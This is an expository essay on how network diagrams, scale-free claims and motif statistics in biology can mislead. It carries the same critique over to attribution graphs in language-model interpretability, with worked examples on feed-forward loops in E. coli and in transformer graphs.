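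Krzywinski's remedy, the hive plot, places nodes along a few straight axes according to properties that the researcher chooses. For the gene regulatory network of the bacterium *E. coli*, one axis holds genes that only regulate others, another holds genes that both regulate and are regulated, and the last holds genes that are only regulated. A node's position along its axis depends on how many connections it has. Krzywinski drew the function calls in the Linux operating system in the same way. The two networks look much alike as hairballs, but their hive plots are easy to tell apart because most of the bacterium's genes are on the last axis, while Linux has many more nodes on the first two.

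BioFabric, another program, draws every node as a horizontal line and every edge as a separate vertical line, so edges never overlap. Both layouts make a network easier to read and compare, but they cannot correct false interactions or add missing ones. A reader of the *E. coli* plot still cannot tell what the cell would do if a regulator stopped working.

### What the edges do

Arthur Lander, a systems biologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued in 2010 that the hairball had become the emblem of systems biology, as the double helix had been for molecular biology, but that people often misunderstood what it stood for. Bulk methods speed up the discovery of nodes and edges, which molecular biologists had always done. In his view, systems biologists should study how the network behaves, which depends mostly on the quantitative details of the edges. For example, an enzyme may have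 to attach phosphates to a protein at several sites, releasing the protein after each one. This can make the protein respond abruptly to a gradual rise in a signal. A biologist can derive that effect from equations but cannot see it in an arrow from the enzyme to the protein.

Lander then imagined a different hairball, whose nodes are bodies of knowledge. The cell cycle and the daily cycle of sleep and waking are separate subjects, but both depend on an oscillator that runs by itself and responds to outside inputs. Biologists can extend the idea of oscillation from time to space and connect both subjects to zebra stripes, the segments of a vertebrate's body and the patterns on seashells. These connections are not causal, since zebra stripes have no effect on seashells. For Lander, people gain understanding by seeing such connections, so a student who looks up the right answer on a phone may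 not understand it.

People make these connections with models, which are simpler than the data behind them. If biologists find that a group of proteins form a complex, and that cells cannot splice RNA when any of them is missing, they will probably call the complex a splicing machine. This description is a choice, because many models fit any set of data, and scientists pick one that connects the data to other things they know. Lander therefore judged models by their usefulness and thought it misguided to speak of validating them. For example, people still use Newton's laws, although they are only approximately true.

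Lander objected especially to the belief that a model is useful only if it makes predictions for experiments. He adapted an old joke in which someone who wrongly thinks that frogs hear with their legs correctly predicts that a frog without legs will not jump on command. Models can also explain, suggest analogies, raise new questions or show trade-offs. Lander expected that even if biologists had tested every hypothesis they could imagine, they would need models more than ever to make sense of the results.

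The frog joke is a better argument against badly chosen predictions than against prediction in general. A legless frog fails to jump whether it hears with its legs or its ears, so its failure is not evidence for either theory. Testing whether a frog with intact legs and blocked ears jumps on command would distinguish the theories, because they predict different results. A hairball falls short by either standard, because an undirected edge between two proteins does not connect them to a wider idea or imply what would happen to one if the other disappeared.

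### The dispute over scale-free networks

A connection between distant subjects can be satisfying and still mislead. In 1999, the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed that very different networks share the same pattern of degrees, where a node's degree is its number of edges. The pattern is a power law:

*share of nodes with degree k ∝ k^(−γ)*

The exponent γ usually lies between 2 and 3. If it is 2.5, nodes with 10 edges are about 316 times as common as nodes with 100, so most nodes have few edges and a few hubs have very many. Researchers call such networks scale-free. Barabási and Albert explained them by preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections. *Power laws in biological networks* treats the internet, the web and the networks inside cells as examples of the same approach. Biologists suggested that gene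 duplication has a similar effect in protein networks, which let one simple model cover both cells and computer networks, much as Lander's oscillator covered both sleep and seashells. A copied gene makes a protein with the same partners as the original, so proteins with many partners are the most likely to gain another.

In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), Broido and Clauset tested the claim that real networks are typically scale-free on 927 data sets, just over half of them biological. They fitted a power law to each and compared it with alternatives such as the log-normal distribution, which can look almost the same in samples of realistic size. Only 4% of the data sets showed the strongest grade of evidence for a scale-free network, and 52% showed the weakest. A few biological networks qualified as strongly scale-free.

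In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* (2018), Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues replied that no noisy real process could produce the pure power law that Broido and Clauset had looked for. Their definition also accepts *ℓ(k) × k^(−γ)*, where *ℓ(k)* changes only slowly at high degrees, so a network can depart from the power law at low degrees. Under this definition, 49% of the undirected networks they examined counted as scale-free. But they also showed that no statistical test can establish whether a finite network meets the definition, and they called their own cut-off arbitrary. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019), a further reply, attributed many departures from the power law to the limited size of the samples.

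The two sides therefore disagree partly about a definition, but for protein networks there is also a more basic doubt about the data. Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues combined 41,862 studies into one human network whose degrees fitted a power law (*Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, 2024). But among the individual studies with at least 200 interactions, those that did not fit outnumbered those that did by about 3.5 to 1. Combining the studies could have produced the pattern, because biologists use some proteins, such as those linked to cancer, as bait far more often than others.

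To see how large an effect this bias could have, Blumenthal and colleagues simulated a cell in which no proteins interact at all. They used each protein as bait as often as real researchers had and let one test in 1,700 give a false positive. The resulting network still followed a power law. Biologists therefore cannot infer the true interactome's pattern from the combined map, although that pattern may still be a power law.

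Even a genuine power law would explain little about a cell. Broido and Clauset note that degrees are weak evidence of how a network arose, because several processes besides preferential attachment produce power laws. Degrees are even weaker evidence of what the network does. Other biologists looked for clues to function in small recurring wiring patterns instead.

### Maps as reference data

The best defence of the maps is that they help biologists decide where to look. In *Time for a human interactome project?*, Vidal compared them to satellite navigation, which shows travellers where they are relative to where they want to go.

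One such use is to guess what an unknown protein does from the proteins it interacts with. *Redundancies in Large-scale Protein Interaction Networks* looked for pairs of yeast proteins that share far more partners than expected by chance. Most of the proteins paired in this way with YKL059C, whose function was not recorded, take part in copying genes into RNA. Its strongest links suggested a more specific role in processing one end of the RNA. Lambourne and colleagues also successfully predicted gene functions from neighbours in a combined yeast map. These predictions are a real benefit and more than redescription, since the functions of almost a thousand yeast proteins remain unknown. However, they only cover which process a protein belongs to, not how that process works.

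In medicine, researchers look for disease modules, groups of genes and proteins that lead to a disease when something disturbs them together. Missing edges make this search especially difficult. *Quantum network medicine* (2022) warns that small modules are likely to break into fragments in a map with so many gaps.

Some researchers now try to fill the gaps with AI. *Predicting protein-protein interactions in the human proteome* (2025) offers three-dimensional models of predicted interactions to suggest hypotheses about protein function and disease. Lambourne and colleagues found that high-confidence AI predictions were about as reliable as established laboratory methods, but their own yeast screen detected over 40 times as many new interactions as the AI map. They consider AI more useful at present for showing how two proteins fit together once an experiment has shown that they bind.

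### Pruning and supernodes

Interpretability researchers now produce hairball diagrams too. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that an attribution graph for one short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B routinely contains 600 to 5,000 features. An experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one.

Researchers usually start by pruning the graph: they rank the features by their influence on the output and keep the top ones until these account for a chosen share of the total influence. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, kept about 585 features in their denser graphs with a share of 0.7, and 40 to 80 in other graphs with a share of 0.4. The smaller graphs are easier to read because they leave out more of the computation. In one of 100 graphs for questions about capitals, no feature remained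 for the state or country that links the city to its capital. A reader of the pruned graph cannot tell whether the model skipped that step or the pruning removed it.

Researchers then merge features that seem to represent the same thing into a supernode. The "Texas features" that Lindsey and colleagues suppressed in Claude 3.5 Haiku were one such group. Merging requires judgement, because many features respond to several things, and researchers often include a feature for the one meaning that fits the prompt. Some features may also be fragments of a continuous structure, which grouping them into separate concepts would not restore.

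Birardi and Paulo report how much a summary of this kind leaves out. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, a published handmade summary has 21 features in five supernodes. Only 30% of the influence from the prompt's words to the output passes through them. Birardi and Paulo's automatic method grouped 458 features into eight supernodes, which raised the share to 53%.

### Automatic labels and what their scores measure

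Patel and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5 mini, do all the grouping and labelling. It first describes each feature using five texts that activate it and the words the feature makes more or less likely. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges, renames or drops groups. Processing a graph this way costs between a few cents and about 60 cents.

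They scored the groups by giving a language model two tests. In feature detection, the model is given a group's description and must pick which one of ten features belongs to the group. In text detection, it must pick which five of ten texts activate the group's features.

| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
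| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Automatic, on addition problems | 87% | 70% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The result for addition shows that these scores reveal little about a mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues had found that a language model adds two numbers along parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the answer. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for about 200 addition problems and obtained 1,885 supernodes, but only 12 were named for any arithmetic mechanism. Most had names like "plus sign" or "digit tokens". The groups still did well on the quizzes because the features in each group were alike. Birardi and Paulo also cite an experiment by Heap and colleagues, in which scores of a similar kind for single features hardly distinguished trained transformers from transformers with random weights.

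The labelling instructions also influence what a reader sees. Patel and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to produce a cohesive graph of the prompt's main meaning and to discard nearly all groups about grammar. Such a graph will look like a chain of concepts even if the network relied partly on sentence structure. The graph also depends on the units used. The same procedure found a group for 60% of the nodes when they were transcoder features, but only 22% when they were the model's raw neurons. With raw neurons, the graph for a question about the capital of Vermont no longer had a Vermont group.

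Changing the features in a group gives better evidence for a label such as "Texas" than a quiz or a good description can. For the questions about capitals, the automatic method found a group for the linking state or country in 97 of 100 graphs. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely.

Birardi and Paulo made such interventions their main test. Their method measures how each feature responds to four or five variations on the prompt, then groups features by fixed rules. To test the groups, they suppressed the features for one American city, state and capital, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model named the new capital. It did so for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers and 4.2% for features chosen only for their influence. The success rate for questions about painters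 was only 18.9%. In three of the four subject areas, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, so the loss of an answer is poor evidence that a label is right.

These success rates are somewhat inflated, because Birardi and Paulo counted the best result from seven combinations of groups and also searched for an amplification strength that worked. A successful swap is also weak evidence about the arrows between groups. Some combinations directly amplified the features for the new capital, which could change the answer even if the state features had no effect on it. To test the arrow from Texas to Austin, a researcher has to change only the state features, as Lindsey and colleagues did. Birardi and Paulo do not claim to have identified the full mechanism.

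## Does a frequent wiring pattern show that it serves a purpose?

Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel looked for small pieces of wiring that recur throughout a network, because these are easier to study than the whole network. In Rockefeller University Press' *All in the network family*, Alon compared this to engineering, where people understand a device by breaking it into elementary circuits. The group called a piece of wiring a network motif if it occurs much more often in a real network than in randomised versions of that network.

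This definition is purely statistical, but many biologists also concluded that evolution had kept these patterns because of what they do. Critics have disputed this inference since 2004. The dispute matters for neural networks too, because people have begun to count motifs in attribution graphs.

### Counting feed-forward loops in *E. coli*

*Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli* (Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues, 2002) compiles 577 known interactions between transcription factors and the genes they regulate in this bacterium. The network's nodes are 424 operons, which are groups of neighbouring genes that the cell copies into RNA together. Among patterns of three nodes, the feed-forward loop stood out. In this pattern, A acts on C both directly and through B. For example, in the loop that controls the use of the sugar arabinose, the transcription factor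 Crp regulates the gene for a second transcription factor, AraC, and Crp and AraC both regulate the operon araBAD.

Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, applied the same method to many kinds of network. It has four steps:

1. Find every connected group of three nodes in the real network and count how many groups have each pattern. With directed edges, there are 13 possible patterns.
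2. Randomise the network by swapping edges. Pick two edges at random, such as A → B and C → D, and replace them with A → D and C → B, unless one of the new edges already exists. After many swaps the wiring is scrambled, but every node still has as many incoming and outgoing edges as before.
3. Make 1,000 randomised networks in this way and count the patterns in each.
4. Compare the real count with the randomised counts:

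*Z = (count in the real network − mean count in the randomised networks) / standard deviation of the randomised counts*

The randomised networks are the null model. They keep each node's number of edges because a few transcription factors regulate very many operons, and such hubs produce large numbers of some patterns however the rest of the network is wired. For three-node patterns, they also keep each node's number of mutual edges, which are pairs of edges running in opposite directions between the same two nodes.

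In the *E. coli* network, Milo and colleagues counted 40 feed-forward loops, compared with 7 ± 3 in the randomised networks. These figures give Z = (40 − 7) / 3 = 11. The paper's Z-score is 10, presumably because the published mean and standard deviation are rounded.

| Network | Feed-forward loops | In randomised networks | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in *E. coli* | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
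| Gene regulation in yeast | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| An electronic logic chip | 424 | 2 ± 2 | 285 |

Z-scores tend to rise with the size of the network, so the chip's score does not mean the loop is 28 times as important there as in the bacterium. According to the paper's *Supplementary Web material*, a pattern also needed more than a high score to count as a motif: it had to occur at least four times with entirely different nodes, and its count had to be more than 10% above the randomised mean.

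### From frequency to selection

Shen-Orr and colleagues took the high counts as a sign that motifs may have specific functions in processing information. They suggested, for example, that a feed-forward loop could let the bacterium ignore brief signals. Milo and colleagues found an excess of feed-forward loops in gene regulation, nervous systems and logic chips, which all process information, but fewer than expected in food webs, whose edges show which species eat which. They concluded that motifs reflect the processes that generated each type of network.

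The weakness of this argument is that it relies heavily on the null model. If random swaps almost never produce 40 loops, something other than random swapping produced them. That could be selection for what the loop does, but it could also be anything else that shapes a network and whose effects the swaps remove.

### Random networks with the same motifs

In *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004) built a toy network in which nothing favours any pattern for its function. They placed 900 nodes on a 30-by-30 grid and connected them at random, with nearby nodes more likely to connect than distant ones. They then applied the test of Milo and colleagues, with 2,000 randomised networks. The feed-forward loop and the two four-node motifs from the worm's nervous system were all significantly over-represented.

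When nodes connect mostly to nearby nodes, neighbours of the same node are usually close to each other and therefore likely to connect, which closes a triangle. Swapping edges at random ignores distance and breaks up these clusters. Neurons in the worm also tend to connect to nearby neurons, so its motifs could come from the layout of its body.

Artzy-Randrup and colleagues made a similar point about networks that grow by preferential attachment, the process that Barabási and Albert proposed for scale-free networks. Feed-forward loops were over-represented when every edge ran from an older node to a newer one, and under-represented when the edges had random directions. A biologist who used the standard test would conclude that evolution had favoured the loop in the first network and worked against it in the second, although neither involved any selection.

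Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Science* with *Response to comment on "Network motifs"* (2004). According to an online discussion of the exchange, *Coevolution of spatial and synaptic distribution of neurons in C elegans*, they replied that the positions of the neurons are themselves a result of selection. Even if that is true, it does not show that the motifs serve a purpose. Evolution could have placed neurons close together to save on wiring, for instance, and the loops would then result from that placement without having any use of their own.

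Itzkovitz and Alon, two members of the group, soon gave a stronger answer in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*. They worked out which patterns to expect in a network wired only by distance. Besides the feed-forward loop, three nodes can form a feedback loop, in which A acts on B, B on C, and C on A. Each of the three edges in a triangle can point either way, which gives eight arrangements. Six are feed-forward loops and two are feedback loops, so distance alone should produce three feed-forward loops for every feedback loop. This ratio stays the same however quickly connections become rarer with distance.

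The worm's full network has about 22 feed-forward loops for every feedback loop. Its network of strong connections, those with at least five synapses, has no feedback loops. Itzkovitz and Alon therefore added a preferred direction to the model, because signals in the worm flow from sensory neurons, mostly in the head, towards motor neurons. With a strong preference, the model matched the full network on patterns without mutual edges. However, it could not explain why mutual edges are so common, and it did not fit the network of strong connections.

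Itzkovitz and Alon concluded that biological function had also shaped the wiring. Their results rule out the simplest geometric explanations, but a more realistic model of how the worm's neurons grow might still produce the same counts. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues had never offered their grid as a realistic model.

### By-products of a growing genome

Distance matters less for gene regulation, since a transcription factor can reach genes anywhere in a bacterium. Here the main alternative to selection as an explanation for motifs is the way genomes grow. In 2006, Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde asked whether motifs are the "spandrels" of cellular complexity. Biologists use the word for traits that arise as by-products of something else, after the roughly triangular areas that form between neighbouring arches when a builder makes a row of them. Solé and Valverde argued that motifs are by-products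 of gene duplication and the later gain and loss of links.

A feed-forward loop, for example, could arise without being useful at any step. Suppose transcription factor A regulates its own gene and gene C, and a DNA copying error gives the cell a second copy of A's gene, called B. At first A and B are identical, so each regulates itself, the other and C. If a mutation later removes the link from B to A, A still regulates B and both still regulate C, which makes a feed-forward loop. The starting point is common, since half of the transcription factors in the data of Shen-Orr and colleagues regulate themselves.

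Some evidence suggests that duplication is not the whole explanation. Meshi, Shlomi and Ruppin (2007), in *Evolutionary conservation and over-representation of functionally enriched network patterns*, cite earlier research on the motifs in *E. coli* and yeast. That research found that the many copies of a motif probably do not descend from one ancestral copy, and that unrelated genes had come to be wired in the same way. This makes it unlikely that evolution repeatedly duplicated whole loops, but it is weaker evidence against the case above, in which only one gene duplicates.

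### How far the numbers can be trusted

The choice of null model can also change the result for *E. coli* itself. Konagurthu and Lesk recounted the network in *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks* (2008) and found the same 40 feed-forward loops. But their randomised networks had 24.1 ± 12.3 loops, not the earlier 7 ± 3, so the Z-score was only 1.29. They called the difference surprising, and got similar results with a second randomisation method.

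Transcription factors that regulate themselves may explain the discrepancy. Konagurthu and Lesk used a network with 577 interactions, 58 more than the 519 in the network Milo and colleagues used. Shen-Orr and colleagues report exactly 58 self-regulating links. If the randomisation treats a self-link as an ordinary edge, it will turn most of these links into edges between different operons. Many of the new edges will join two transcription factors, a connection that every feed-forward loop needs. If this is the reason, 7 is the fairer comparison, because a self-link cannot be part of a feed-forward loop in the real network.

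Konagurthu and Lesk found that 961 of the 997 feed-forward loops in their largest yeast network depend on 114 links between transcription factors. When two hubs regulate many of the same genes, a single link between them completes a loop with each shared gene. Each of the 114 links completes more than eight loops on average, so the 997 loops represent far fewer than 997 separate evolutionary events.

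*Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology* (Fodor, Brand and colleagues, 2020) examined the statistics behind the test. A p-value is the probability that a randomised network would contain at least as many copies of a pattern as the real one. If none of 1,000 randomised networks contains that many, the p-value is probably below a few in a thousand, but the count cannot show how far below. To estimate smaller p-values, researchers usually convert the Z-score to a p-value by assuming that the randomised counts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

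Fodor and colleagues found that the pattern counts often follow distributions quite different from the normal distribution. For example, a study of fruit fly proteins by Vinayagam and colleagues reported a Z-score of 2,011.9. Under a normal distribution, this implies a p-value of about 10^−878,959, but Fodor and colleagues calculated that no pattern in that network could have a p-value below 10^−20,538.

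The results can also change when researchers repeat the test. Fodor and colleagues ran it four times for one pattern in a newer *E. coli* network with 3,885 edges, using 10,000 randomised networks each time. The p-value ranged from 0.011, just above the usual cut-off of 0.01 for significance, to 10^−29. Under a normal distribution, these values correspond to Z-scores of about 2.3 and 11.

This happens because the software makes each randomised network by swapping more edges in the previous one. Successive networks can resemble each other even after thousands of attempted swaps, and all the networks in a run can be similar. The 10,000 networks then carry only as much information as a much smaller independent sample. Fodor and colleagues chose this pattern to illustrate the problem, so the counts of other patterns may be more stable.

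A better sampling method would make the results repeatable but would not fix the other faults. The counts of different patterns often depend on each other. For one pair of patterns in *E. coli*, the correlation across the randomised networks was −0.999, meaning that one became rarer as the other became more common, so the results for the two patterns amount to a single finding. The label "motif" can also become too broad to distinguish between patterns. A study of human cells by Zhao and colleagues applied it to 12 of the 13 possible three-node patterns.

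### Are frequent patterns more useful?

If selection made motifs frequent, frequent patterns should show more signs of function than other patterns. Meshi and colleagues tested this in yeast, using the parts of the regulatory network that are active in five situations, such as cell division and the response to DNA damage. They checked whether the three genes in a pattern tend to take part in the same recorded biological process. The feed-forward loop was over-represented in three of the five situations, but its genes shared a process unusually often in only one of them. Across all patterns, they found no correlation between frequency and this measure of function.

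The measure is rough, since genes with different recorded roles can still form a working loop. A computer simulation allows a more direct test. In *Do Motifs Reflect Evolved Function?*, Knabe, Nehaniv and Schilstra (2008) evolved artificial gene networks towards chosen behaviours, so they knew exactly what selection had favoured. The resulting networks had significant motifs. The researchers then removed single edges and measured how much worse each network performed. On average, removing an edge from the most significant motif harmed performance about as much as removing any other edge, though the results varied enormously. Motif counts also differed more among networks evolved for the same task than between tasks.

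The simulation used simplified networks, and real cells may differ, but it shows that selection for a behaviour can produce networks with motifs that matter no more to that behaviour than the rest of the wiring.

### Feed-forward loops in attribution graphs

The attribution graph for the Dallas prompt also contains a feed-forward loop, because the Dallas features promote "Austin" both directly and through the Texas features. Lindsey and colleagues noted that it resembles the loops in Alon's work. In 2020, Zambra, Maritan and Testolin counted motifs more systematically in multi-layer perceptrons, which have a much simpler design than transformers.

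A tool called Circuit-Motifs analyzes attribution graphs. Neuronpedia (2026), a website where researchers make and share such graphs, lists it as a community project by Michael J. Kenney. A forum post from February 2026 describes what the tool found in 99 graphs of prompts ranging from arithmetic to requests the model refused. The post is weak evidence because the forum's filter automatically rejected it, but readers can check its reasoning.

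The post reports an excess of feed-forward loops in all 99 graphs, with an average Z-score of 25.7. It also reports that feedback loops and patterns with mutual edges are rarer than in the null model, with average Z-scores between −15 and −17 for the main patterns with mutual edges. According to the post, the null model allows edges only from earlier layers to later ones.

The last two statements contradict each other. If no edge can run backwards, a randomised network cannot contain a feedback loop or a mutual edge. The mean count and standard deviation are then both zero, so the Z-score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A pattern that never occurs in the real graph can score −15 only if its mean count in the randomised networks is 15 standard deviations above zero. The null model must therefore have included backward edges, contrary to its description.

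Attribution graphs cannot contain backward edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines them as "weighted acyclic digraphs", which means directed graphs where no path leads back to its starting point. Any three nodes in such a graph that are all connected to each other can therefore be put in an order where the first has arrows to the second and third, and the second has an arrow to the third. This pattern is a feed-forward loop, so every triangle in an acyclic graph is one.

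A null model that allows backward edges will produce a high Z-score from this fact alone. Suppose an acyclic graph has 2,000 triangles, and we randomise it by keeping every edge in place and tossing a coin for its direction. On average, a quarter of the triangles become feedback loops, which leaves 1,500 feed-forward loops, with a standard deviation of about 19. The real graph then has a Z-score of about 26 simply because its edges never point backwards. The forum analysis rewired its graphs differently, so its score may also reflect something other than acyclicity, but we cannot separate the two effects from the score alone.

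The number of loops also depends on how researchers draw the graph. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) draws an arrow from every component of a transformer to every later one, so any three attention heads from three different layers form a feed-forward loop. In GPT-2 small, this gives 380,160 loops among the heads alone, even before training. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) computes edges only from one layer to the next, so its graph cannot contain feed-forward loops, which need an edge that skips a layer.

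The forum analysis also found signs of this dependence. For 21 prompts, it compared graphs made with ordinary transcoders and with cross-layer transcoders. The feed-forward loop was the leading pattern in all 21 graphs made with ordinary transcoders, but a simple chain (A → B → C) led in 13 of those made with cross-layer transcoders. The overall mix of patterns was also much the same for all types of task, so motif counts would do little to distinguish how a model adds numbers from how it refuses a request.

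### A more informative null model

A useful null model for attribution graphs would allow a swap only if both new edges run forwards. All the randomised graphs would then be acyclic, and we could test whether the real graph has more triangles than expected from its layers and the number of edges at each node.

The toy network of Artzy-Randrup and colleagues suggests a further control. If features mostly influence others in nearby layers, or at the same position in the text, they will form clusters with many triangles. The randomised graphs should therefore have as many edges between each pair of layers and positions as the real graph.

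Near-copies of a feature cause a problem similar to gene duplication. If each of the seven successive Copenhagen features in the graph for the Zagreb prompt fed all the later ones, that one concept would account for 35 feed-forward loops. The strongest loop the forum analysis found in a Dallas graph looks like an example, since it runs from the word "state" to one feature in layer 1 and another in layer 2. Researchers could merge such features into supernodes before counting loops.

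Researchers could also make attribution graphs for a network with the same design but random weights, and prune them in the same way. If loops were more common in the trained network, training would be a likely cause. Biologists can't make this comparison because they have no version of *E. coli* that never evolved.

Even if training makes a wiring pattern more frequent than expected, the pattern could still be a by-product. The edge-removal test of Knabe and colleagues would apply directly here. Researchers could block one path of a loop and see whether the network's answer changes more than when they block an equally strong path elsewhere. A contributor to Neuronpedia likewise describes attribution graphs in general as offering hypotheses for intervention experiments to test.

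Artzy-Randrup and colleagues proposed another test for biology: checking whether the same motif controls the same function in many different organisms. Interpretability researchers could do this with models trained separately on different data. If the same kind of loop kept appearing for the same task, and models with a similar design lacked it for other tasks, a purpose would explain the loop much better than chance or architecture.

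## Can function be read off the wiring?

Counting how often a pattern occurs cannot show what it does, but biologists can also work out its behaviour from the arrows and then measure that behaviour in living cells. The feed-forward loop is the best-known success of this approach.

### The delay in a feed-forward loop

Suppose that a signal activates the transcription factor A, and A switches on the gene for B. The cell makes C only while A and B are both active, which is called an AND rule. Once A is active, the cell makes B at a steady rate β. It also loses a fixed fraction α of its B every minute, because proteins break down and a growing cell dilutes them:

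*rate of change of B = β − αB*

If there is no B at the start, its amount rises quickly at first and then levels off at B_max, which equals β/α:

*B(t) = B_max × (1 − e^(−αt))*

The gene for C responds to B only above some threshold K. Setting B(T) equal to K and solving for T gives the time that passes before the cell starts to make C:

*T = (1/α) × ln[1 / (1 − K/B_max)]*

When the signal stops, A becomes inactive. One of the two conditions for making C is then no longer met, so production stops immediately, no matter how much B is left.

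*The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* (Yang, Rousseau and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss rate of a typical *E. coli* protein at about 0.01 per minute, mostly from dilution. If K is 20% of B_max, the delay is 100 × ln(1/0.8), or about 22 minutes. A signal that lasts only 10 minutes brings B to less than 10% of its maximum, so the cell never starts to make C. The loop therefore filters out brief signals, as Shen-Orr and colleagues had suggested, but responds immediately when a long signal ends.

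Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003), in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, tested this prediction on the arabinose loop in *E. coli*. In this loop, Crp is A, AraC is B and the operon araBAD is C. Crp becomes active when it binds cAMP, a small molecule that signals a lack of glucose, and AraC becomes active when it binds arabinose. They supplied plenty of arabinose, added or removed cAMP, and followed the genes' activity with a fluorescent protein.

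The researchers used the genes for digesting lactose as a control. Domedel-Puig, Pournara and Wernisch (2010), in *Statistical model comparison applied to common network motifs*, explain that these make a good control because they also need Crp and a second input, but Crp does not regulate that second input, so the arrow from A to B is missing. After the researchers added cAMP, the arabinose genes responded about 20 minutes later than the lactose genes. After they removed it, there was no such delay. The two sets of genes differ in other ways too, but the results match the prediction for both adding and removing cAMP.

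### The same arrows with a different rule

Besides the three arrows, the derivation relied on the assumptions that every arrow activates its target, that C needs both A and B, and that B builds up slowly compared with the time A takes to act.

Changing only the rule at C moves the delay. Under an OR rule, either A or B is enough, so the cell starts to make C as soon as A becomes active. When A stops, B is still present and keeps the gene for C switched on until its amount falls from B_max to K. This takes (1/α) × ln(B_max/K). With the same loss rate of 0.01 per minute, the two rules give these delays:

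| K as a share of B_max | AND rule: delay before C starts | OR rule: delay before C stops |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22 minutes | 161 minutes |
| 50% | 69 minutes | 69 minutes |
| 90% | 230 minutes | 11 minutes |

*E. coli* also has a loop of this second type. Kalir, Mangan and Alon (2005), in *A coherent feed-forward loop with a SUM input function prolongs flagella expression*, studied the genes for the motor that turns the bacterium's flagella, the filaments it swims with. The master regulator FlhDC activates a second regulator, FliA, and their effects on the motor genes add up, much like an OR rule. The genes stayed active for about an hour after FlhDC had stopped working, so a short interruption of the signal does not stop the cell from building a motor. A plain diagram of this loop looks the same as a plain diagram of the arabinose loop.

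A loop's function also depends on whether each arrow activates or represses. *Structure and function of the feed-forward loop network motif* (Mangan and Alon, 2003) analyses all eight combinations. In four of them, the direct and indirect paths have the same effect on C, which delays C's response when the input switches on or when it switches off, but not both. In the other four, the paths have opposite effects, which speeds up the response. For example, if A activates both B and C, and B represses C, then C rises fast at first because little B is present, and B later holds it at a lower level.

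According to the course text *Analysis of feedforward loops*, there are 16 kinds of feed-forward loop, because each combination of signs allows two possible rules at C. The text reports that about 46% of the loops in *E. coli* have three activating arrows, and about 37% have a B that represses C. The first kind delays C's response and the second accelerates it, so a biologist who knows only that three genes form a feed-forward loop cannot reliably guess which of the two it does.

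Even the signs and the rule together do not always determine what a loop does. Yang and colleagues varied how tightly A and B bind to the gene for C in a more detailed model. An AND loop delayed switching on over much of the range, as expected, but it caused no noticeable delay in some regions and delayed only switching off at certain extreme values.

Inferring the rule from measurements can also be hard. When Domedel-Puig and colleagues refitted the arabinose data, one Bayesian measure favoured an AND rule over an OR rule by about 15 to 1, but two other measures favoured OR. For the flagella data, the same Bayesian measure ranked a model with no second path above the loop, even when the loop included added time delays. These data come from experiments that switched one input on and off and recorded only C. An experiment that varied A and B separately would test the rule more directly.

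### Opposite responses from the bi-fan

The bi-fan is a pattern of four genes in which A and B each regulate both C and D. In *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) took four variants from yeast that differ in which arrows activate and which repress. They modelled each with about 30 differential equations for transcription factor binding and the production of RNA and protein. They added a fifth variant in which all the arrows activate but an OR rule replaces the AND rule.

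Ingram and colleagues gave the bi-fan variants steady inputs, hour-long pulses of both inputs together, and pulses of one input after the other. With steady inputs and the same rate constants, one variant passed its inputs through to its outputs, one responded only when both inputs were present, and one responded to either. The responses to pulses also differed in size, steepness and peak time. They concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour.

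A diagram that marked activation and repression would distinguish some of these variants, but not the AND and OR versions. Those have identical arrows but respond in opposite ways when only one input is present. The researchers added the OR version themselves, so their study does not show that yeast uses both, only that the arrows would look the same if it did.

### Every possible circuit of three genes

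Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, surveyed every circuit in a simpler model instead of relying on such examples. In their Boolean model, every gene is either on or off, and all the genes update together in steps. In a three-gene circuit, each gene has a lookup table that gives its next state for each of the circuit's eight possible states. The three tables have 24 on-or-off entries in total, so there are 2^24 = 16,777,216 possible circuits. An arrow runs from one gene to another only if the first gene's state ever affects the second's next state. By this definition, the circuits have only 104 different wirings.

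Payne and Wagner defined a function as a starting state paired with the steady state the circuit reaches from it. If a circuit reaches different steady states from different starting states, each combination of such pairs counts as another function.

| Wiring | Number of possible functions |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop of three genes | 12 |
| Feed-forward loop | 64 |
| Three genes with no arrows | 64 |
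| Median of all 104 wirings | 994 |
| All nine possible arrows | 28,990 |

A reader could not easily guess which of these functions a given circuit has. Even among the circuits with all nine arrows, no single function is found in more than about 2% of them.

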